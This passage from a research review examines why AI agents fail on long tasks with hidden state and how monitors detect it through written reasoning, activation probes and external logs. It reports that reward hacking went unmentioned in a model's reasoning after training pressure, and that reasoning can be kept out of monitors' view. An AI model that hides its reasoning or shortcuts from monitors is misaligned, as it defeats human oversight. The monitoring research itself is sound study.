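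Other results depart from the constant-hazard model in the opposite direction, with success falling faster than it predicts. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT's success rates at successive levels were 41%, 26% and 7%. A constant hazard would have given about 86%, 79% and 74%, assuming each level added one subtask as hard as the first. The error rate that Guo and colleagues fitted for long written calculations also rose with each step.

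The horizons are uncertain. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set has few very long tasks and that the times people need to complete them are more often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

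METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continue to improve quickly on work that a program can check but are weaker on work that requires judgment. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

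Forecasts based on the length of benchmark tasks may also transfer poorly to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. Real work has vaguer goals and involves more people than benchmark tasks, so hidden state is only one possible reason for the gap.

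### A task with 100 steps

An invented example shows how hidden state could make length a poor guide. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. At an ordinary step, the current observation shows what to do, and the agent is right 99.9% of the time. At a *hidden-state step*, the right action depends on something out of view, such as whether a colleague has already sent an invoice, and the agent is right 85% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success with *h* hidden-state steps is

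*S* = 0.999^(100 − *h*) × 0.85^*h*.

| Hidden-state steps out of 100 | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% |
| 1 | 77.0% |
| 5 | 40.3% |
| 10 | 18.0% |
| 20 | 3.6% |

All five tasks have the same length. One step that depends on hidden state lowers the chance of finishing as much as about 162 ordinary steps do, so an agent would be almost as likely to finish 1,000 ordinary steps (36.8%) as 100 steps of which five depend on hidden state.

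A forecaster who knew only the length would give every 100-step task the same chance. If half the tasks had 5 hidden-state steps and half had 20, the best single forecast would be about 22%, which is right on average but badly wrong for both groups. Length would predict results well if the proportion of hidden-state steps were the same in every task, because the number of hidden-state steps would then rise with length. A forecast based on length could therefore succeed on one benchmark and fail on another where more of the relevant facts are out of view.

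These estimates are sensitive to the assumptions. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes at hidden-state steps, its chance of success would rise from 40% to 62% with five such steps and from 4% to 19% with twenty. Mistakes may also share a cause. If all the hidden-state steps in a task depended on one fact, which the agent got right 85% of the time and then used consistently, its chance of success would be about 77% with five steps and 78% with twenty. A useful forecast would therefore have to account for how many separate facts the agent needs and how often they change, as well as how many steps use them.

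### Testing the prediction

None of these studies tests whether dependence on hidden state predicts failure on new, real tasks better than length does. METR's curves use only human completion time, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* varies the number of subtasks, and Froger and colleagues compare separate tasks with sequences. The closest result is MemGUI-Bench's gap between memory-intensive and standard tasks, which may partly reflect differences in task length.

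In a proper test, raters who didn't know how any agent had done would mark the steps in each task that depend on facts out of view. Researchers would then fit one forecast using length alone and another using length and the marked steps, and compare their accuracy on tasks not used to fit either one. The tasks should include short ones with much hidden state and long ones with little, because otherwise the two forecasts would be hard to tell apart. Forecasts made during a run need a similar check against successful runs, and the evidence that a fading plan precedes deviations lacked an adequate check of this kind.

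Labelled failures cannot replace this test, because they don't show how often the same lapse occurs in successful runs. If an agent forgets an earlier result in 30% of its failed runs and 30% of its successful runs, that lapse doesn't help to predict failure. A type of failure can also grow as a share of all failures without becoming more common, because other types have become rarer.

A label also describes where a run went wrong, which may not be why it went wrong. In one run from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent on a shopping site finds that its latest cancelled order cost $365.42. It writes that it will report the total after visiting the video games page, then keeps navigating until it reaches the 60-step limit. The paper labels this "history error accumulation", but a bad plan or a misread instruction could produce much the same behavior. For its example runs, the paper chooses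 the nearest cause at the turning point, so a bad plan that resulted from a forgotten fact may well be labeled "planning error".

To find the cause of a mistake, researchers would have to restart the run just before it and change one thing at a time. For example, they could restate the forgotten fact in some reruns and supply a better plan in others.

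## What monitors can learn from reasoning, activations and outside records

Restarting a failed run can reveal why it failed, but only after the failure. A *monitor* is a program or a second model that checks an agent while it works and flags actions or runs that look wrong. It can use the agent's written reasoning, its activations, or records from outside the agent, such as an event log or the contents of a database.

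Each source reveals different things depending on how the agent formed its view of the situation. Suppose an agent notes that beta.log is unlocked, a background job then locks the file, and the agent prepares to move it. A useful monitor would detect that the file is now locked, or that the agent missed the change.

### Why long computations appear in text

A transformer can pass a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and then reading it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written reasoning, which serves as the model's working memory. If a sophisticated cyberattack requires a chain that long, some of the reasoning has to appear in text that a monitor can read.

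The argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* from a *propensity* to write out reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. A monitor can catch mistakes in both cases, but different training could remove the propensity. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models first learn to predict human writing and so tend to use words in their ordinary senses.

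### Opaque serial depth

How long is too long for one pass? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure. They treat the model's computation as a circuit of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or applies a function to one number. They then mark the points in the circuit that people can interpret, normally the tokens that the model reads and writes. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between such points, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

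depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* for *f* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*)).

The circuit's size may grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant table of every possible input and output. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds.

A tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9 steps. The first layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply a function. The second takes 4, because it must also add four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output takes 3, because it multiplies and adds four numbers but applies no function. By the same method, Google's Gemma 3 models have depths of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, at their maximum text lengths. Doubling the length of the text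 adds only 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

Other architectures allow much longer hidden computations. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of activations per token, *T* the number of tokens and *R* the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
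| Network with recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Transformer that feeds activations back to itself instead of text | *LR*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with a lasting memory made of activations | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

A model of the third kind could update its account of the locks at each reasoning step and write nothing about them.

A model's depth depends on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly. Its depth is at most 23,571 if people can interpret the intermediate drafts, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it resembles. Otherwise, the depth grows roughly with the number of revisions, which can reach 48.

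Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a rule that a developer can apply before training. Tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned them by imitating human-made material, if the developer adds no new kind of output, and if nobody retrains the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

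*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *d* is the number of activations per token, *S* is the length of the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 80 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, this gives 6,880. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. (The Gemma 4 figure is higher, but the estimates use different rules for gates, so they are not directly comparable.)

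Low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because this rule counts text as interpretable even if ordinary training has garbled it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has substantially less monitorable reasoning than its predecessors, although OpenAI's chief scientist put its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

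### State tracking can fit in one pass

These limits do little to force an agent to write out the state it tracks, because a transformer can merge many events in parallel. In the circuits of Sheffield and colleagues, one gate merges two rearrangements of five objects, so combining hundreds of events takes a depth of only about 10. A model with a depth of several thousand has far more depth than it needs, if it has learned a suitable method in training.

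In practice, models often need written reasoning to track state. The small agents in the file-system experiments moved far fewer locked files when they reasoned in writing. But this need comes from what those models learned, not from a limit of the architecture, so a better-trained model might track the same locks silently. If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a lock, a monitor can't take that as proof that the agent has ignored it.

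### What the text leaves out

Written reasoning is most informative when the agent uses it to recompute the state. If the agent lists the events that affected beta.log, a monitor can compare the list with the event log and find any the agent missed. If the agent relies on an earlier note or a surface cue, it may write only "beta.log is unlocked". An agent that had counted the changes correctly might write the same kind of sentence, so the monitor has to check the claim against the event log.

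An agent can act on its reasoning even when that reasoning is false. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave agents reasoning about a different history, the agents often acted on it, even when their own history contradicted it. In such cases, the reasoning is good evidence of the agent's next action but not of what the locks are.

The text may also be incomplete. The argument from depth implies that some of the information a model uses must pass through the text, but Korbak and colleagues point out that other relevant reasoning may stay in the activations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores both legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes what matters). These scores describe a model's default behavior, not what it would write if it were trying to hide something. The paper also advises developers not to train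 models to improve these scores.

A small training run at Google, separate from any production model, illustrates the risk of such training. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of the model's reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

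If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, and those mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have counted slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

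Penalizing an agent for writing "I haven't checked the lock" might similarly remove the admission without making the agent check. This is an extrapolation from the Google run, which concerned shortcuts rather than mistakes about a changing state.

### State probes after a change

A probe on the activations could reveal the agent's view of the locks before the agent writes anything. But a probe that detects only the last written value can appear to detect the current state, because the two are the same until the fact changes. If the written value is still correct in 90% of test cases, such a probe will be 90% accurate and wrong in every other case. Qwen3-8B's direct answers about the locks followed this pattern. They were nearly perfect until the written value went out of date and worse than chance afterwards.

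If an agent carries its state in its activations, the new lock setting should appear there soon after the event, so a probe could detect a missed update early. If the agent recomputes the state, the probe may find nothing until the agent needs the setting for a decision, so a blank reading mid-run doesn't indicate an error. If the agent relies on a cue, the probe may find the old value. A monitor that also has the event log can then compare the two, and a reading of "unlocked" when the log implies "locked" is a warning before the agent moves the file.

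Even if a probe reads the state accurately, the agent may not act on it. In Luo and colleagues' grid experiments, models often chose a worse move when a probe could identify the better one. To be useful for monitoring, a probe therefore has to predict errors in the agent's actions on cases not used to train the probe.

### Predicting failure from activations

Several studies from 2026 predict failure directly, without estimating the state first. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a run would eventually fail and tested them on held-out runs. It reports AUROC, here the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, probes on two small Qwen models reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round. In the WebShop online store, a probe on one of the models reached 0.591 after the first round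 and 0.896 by the third.

A probe can get a high score of this kind without being able to tell when a run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software tasks. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because every run gets the same score.

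The overall score combines comparisons within tasks and between them:

*A*pooled = *wA*within + (1 − *w*)*A*between,

where *w* is the share of comparisons between two runs of the same task by the same model. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was at most 0.00068. A monitor that improved from guessing to perfection within tasks would therefore raise the overall score by at most 0.00034 through those comparisons. A predictor that knew only how often each model had failed each task scored 0.945 overall on one collection.

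They also tested linear probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The probes read the activations after the first, third, fifth or tenth turn and were tested on tasks that were not in their training data. Early in a run, monitors, including these probes, did little better than chance at telling a model's failed attempts at a task from its successful ones, with scores of about 0.50 to 0.55. Some monitors that read the record of the run improved as it went on. In one collection, the within-task score rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, but in another it stayed at chance.

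Agents often lose track of a change by chance in a single run, so the within-task score is the relevant measure of how well a monitor detects this. The overall score can still help a developer decide which tasks to give to an agent. Stopping runs early let agents solve more tasks on a fixed budget only when a simulated monitor's within-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Long reasoning may make early prediction harder too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success from a model's activations before the model had written anything. For GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a linear probe scored 0.64 on one task and a small nonlinear network scored 0.76. The linear probe's lower score doesn't necessarily mean the information was missing from the activations, only that a linear probe could not extract it.

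### Silent failures

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for runs in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without any error message. Their detector needs no examples of failure. From successful runs, it learns the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each of the *d* activations just before the agent acts. It scores a later step by its distance from normal,

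*z* = ‖(*h* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*‖ ÷ √*d*,

and gives the whole run the score of its most unusual step.

On 660 customer-service runs by Llama 3.1 8B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.716 for the number of steps. Each successful run was left out of the definition of "normal" when it was scored. Correcting for length lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.679. Among runs without tool errors, drawn from these 660 and another set, its AUROC was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). These AUROCs compare runs of different tasks, so they may partly measure task difficulty.

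A detector with a moderate ranking score produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that, at a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. Those figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures at that threshold.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Failures caught | False alarms |
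|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 32 | 95 |
| 10 | About 6 | 99 |

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to choose which runs people should review first. An unusual activation doesn't identify its cause, and an agent that confidently relies on an outdated value may look normal.

Probes that look for the step where a run went wrong need a different baseline, such as a rule that always names the last step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains such probes on the activations of a model that reads the transcript. In three of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, the last-step rule was right 67% to 96% of the time, because people or programs had usually labeled the step where the agent gave up as the failure. A probe has to beat that rule before its accuracy is evidence that it has found the mistake.

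### Judging one action or the whole run

Records from outside the agent show what happened, regardless of what the agent wrote or represented internally. A program can use a complete log of lock changes to work out that beta.log is locked and flag the move. This catches the error whether the agent relied on a wrong note, recomputed the state incorrectly or followed a cue, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

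A monitor that judges one action at a time can catch actions that are wrong in any situation, such as sending a secret key to a stranger. But whether moving beta.log is wrong depends on the history, and a monitor that receives only the current screen and the proposed action is itself a snapshot policy. If the screen is the same whether the file is locked or unlocked, the monitor flags the move equally often in both cases. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate then add up to 100%, however capable the monitoring model is.

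Some monitors follow the run as it develops. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses only the observable record, and labels its training data as sound up to the first serious error that the agent never corrects and as heading for failure after that. Errors that the agent later repairs don't count against the run, and a monitor can't tell them from uncorrected errors by looking at a single action.

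A monitor that reads the whole transcript can still fail to tell successful runs from failed ones. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge their customer-service runs, and it called 99% of them failures. When they ranked the runs by the probability of failure it assigned, its AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance. Success depended on the final contents of the database, and both successful and failed runs could end with the same polite handover to a human.

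A monitoring program can instead keep its own table of the state and check each action against it, as in the experiments that enforced the rules of a purchasing project. The program must then track state itself, so missing one event can make every later check wrong.

### Required steps that never come

An agent can also cause harm without taking any action that a monitor should block. For example, it may properly use a secret key to finish a task and then fail to delete its copy. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *obligation* for a required safety measure that the agent has not carried out. They study *guard models*, which read an agent's task and record to judge whether its behavior is safe.

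Feng and colleagues first examined coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether working software is also secure. They counted only runs whose code passed the functional tests, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the cause of each security failure.

| Agent's model | Failed the security tests | Took a forbidden action | Left an obligation unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 81% | 30% | 57% |
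| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 34% | 46% |

A run could have both problems. In one run, DeepSeek added a "Remember me" option to a backup program but no server check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working. One could also label the missing check as a forbidden action, writing an insecure login, so the balance between the two columns depends partly on labelling. The agent also may not have lost track of anything, because it may never have thought of the check.

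ObligationBench tests whether a guard model can read an agent's finished run and list its unfulfilled obligations, meaning what the agent still had to do. To build it, Feng and colleagues ran four agents on 1,000 software and terminal tasks and kept 5,684 valid runs. GPT-5.6 Sol selected and labelled candidates, and two experienced engineers corrected the labels. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete set of obligations in 82.2% of cases. The benchmark has 120 runs with unfulfilled obligations (339 in total, an average of 2.83 per run) and 120 runs without any.

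The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 166 of the 339 obligations (49%). No existing model listed exactly the right set more than 10% of the time. Models did worse when an obligation arose early in the run and when there were several at once. This pattern is consistent with models relying on recent events, but long records and long lists are also harder for other reasons.

Feng and colleagues then trained a model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.52% of the obligations and listed the exact set 21.67% of the time. With help from an 8-billion-parameter version, an agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

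A list of outstanding obligations is a state that changes during a run. Copying a secret key, for example, adds an entry, and deleting the copy removes it. A monitor has to keep this list up to date or recompute it from the run, because the final screen may look the same whether or not the copy was deleted.

Most of the customer-service failures were also omissions. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, they found that only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon. The share of failures containing such an action varies widely, and it reached 87.4% among 199 failures by GPT-4.1 in a telecoms simulation. A monitor that judges single actions may therefore work well for one agent and miss most failures of another.

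### How to validate a monitor

A monitor can pass an ordinary test by following the same cues as the agent. Three checks make this harder:

1. **Change the fact after its last written value.** For a lock, some test histories should contain an odd number of reversals, so that the written value is wrong. Others should contain two or four. A monitor that relies on the written value fails after an odd number, while one that reverses the value whenever it finds any later change fails after an even number.
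2. **Vary the history and keep the current screen and proposed action the same.** The action should be safe after one history and unsafe after the other. Some pairs should end with the agent declaring the task finished, with a required step missing in only one of them.
3. **Measure false alarms as well as misses.** The test should compare successful and failed runs of the same task, and estimate how many alarms would be correct at the failure rate expected in real use.

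The second check's score is the alarm rate in the unsafe versions minus the alarm rate in the safe ones. A snapshot monitor scores zero on average. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 unsafe actions and 70 of 100 matching safe ones, the history has changed its alarm rate by only 10 points, despite its 80% detection rate. Mouseli and Moayedi used a similar measure for agents. They measured how much an update to a file's lock changed how often the agent moved the file, and counted changes in the right direction as positive. With its earlier replies in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with it, out of a maximum of 1.

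False alarms matter more as runs get longer. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of faultless runs of 200 actions. To keep that figure at 10%, it could wrongly flag only about one safe action in 1,900.
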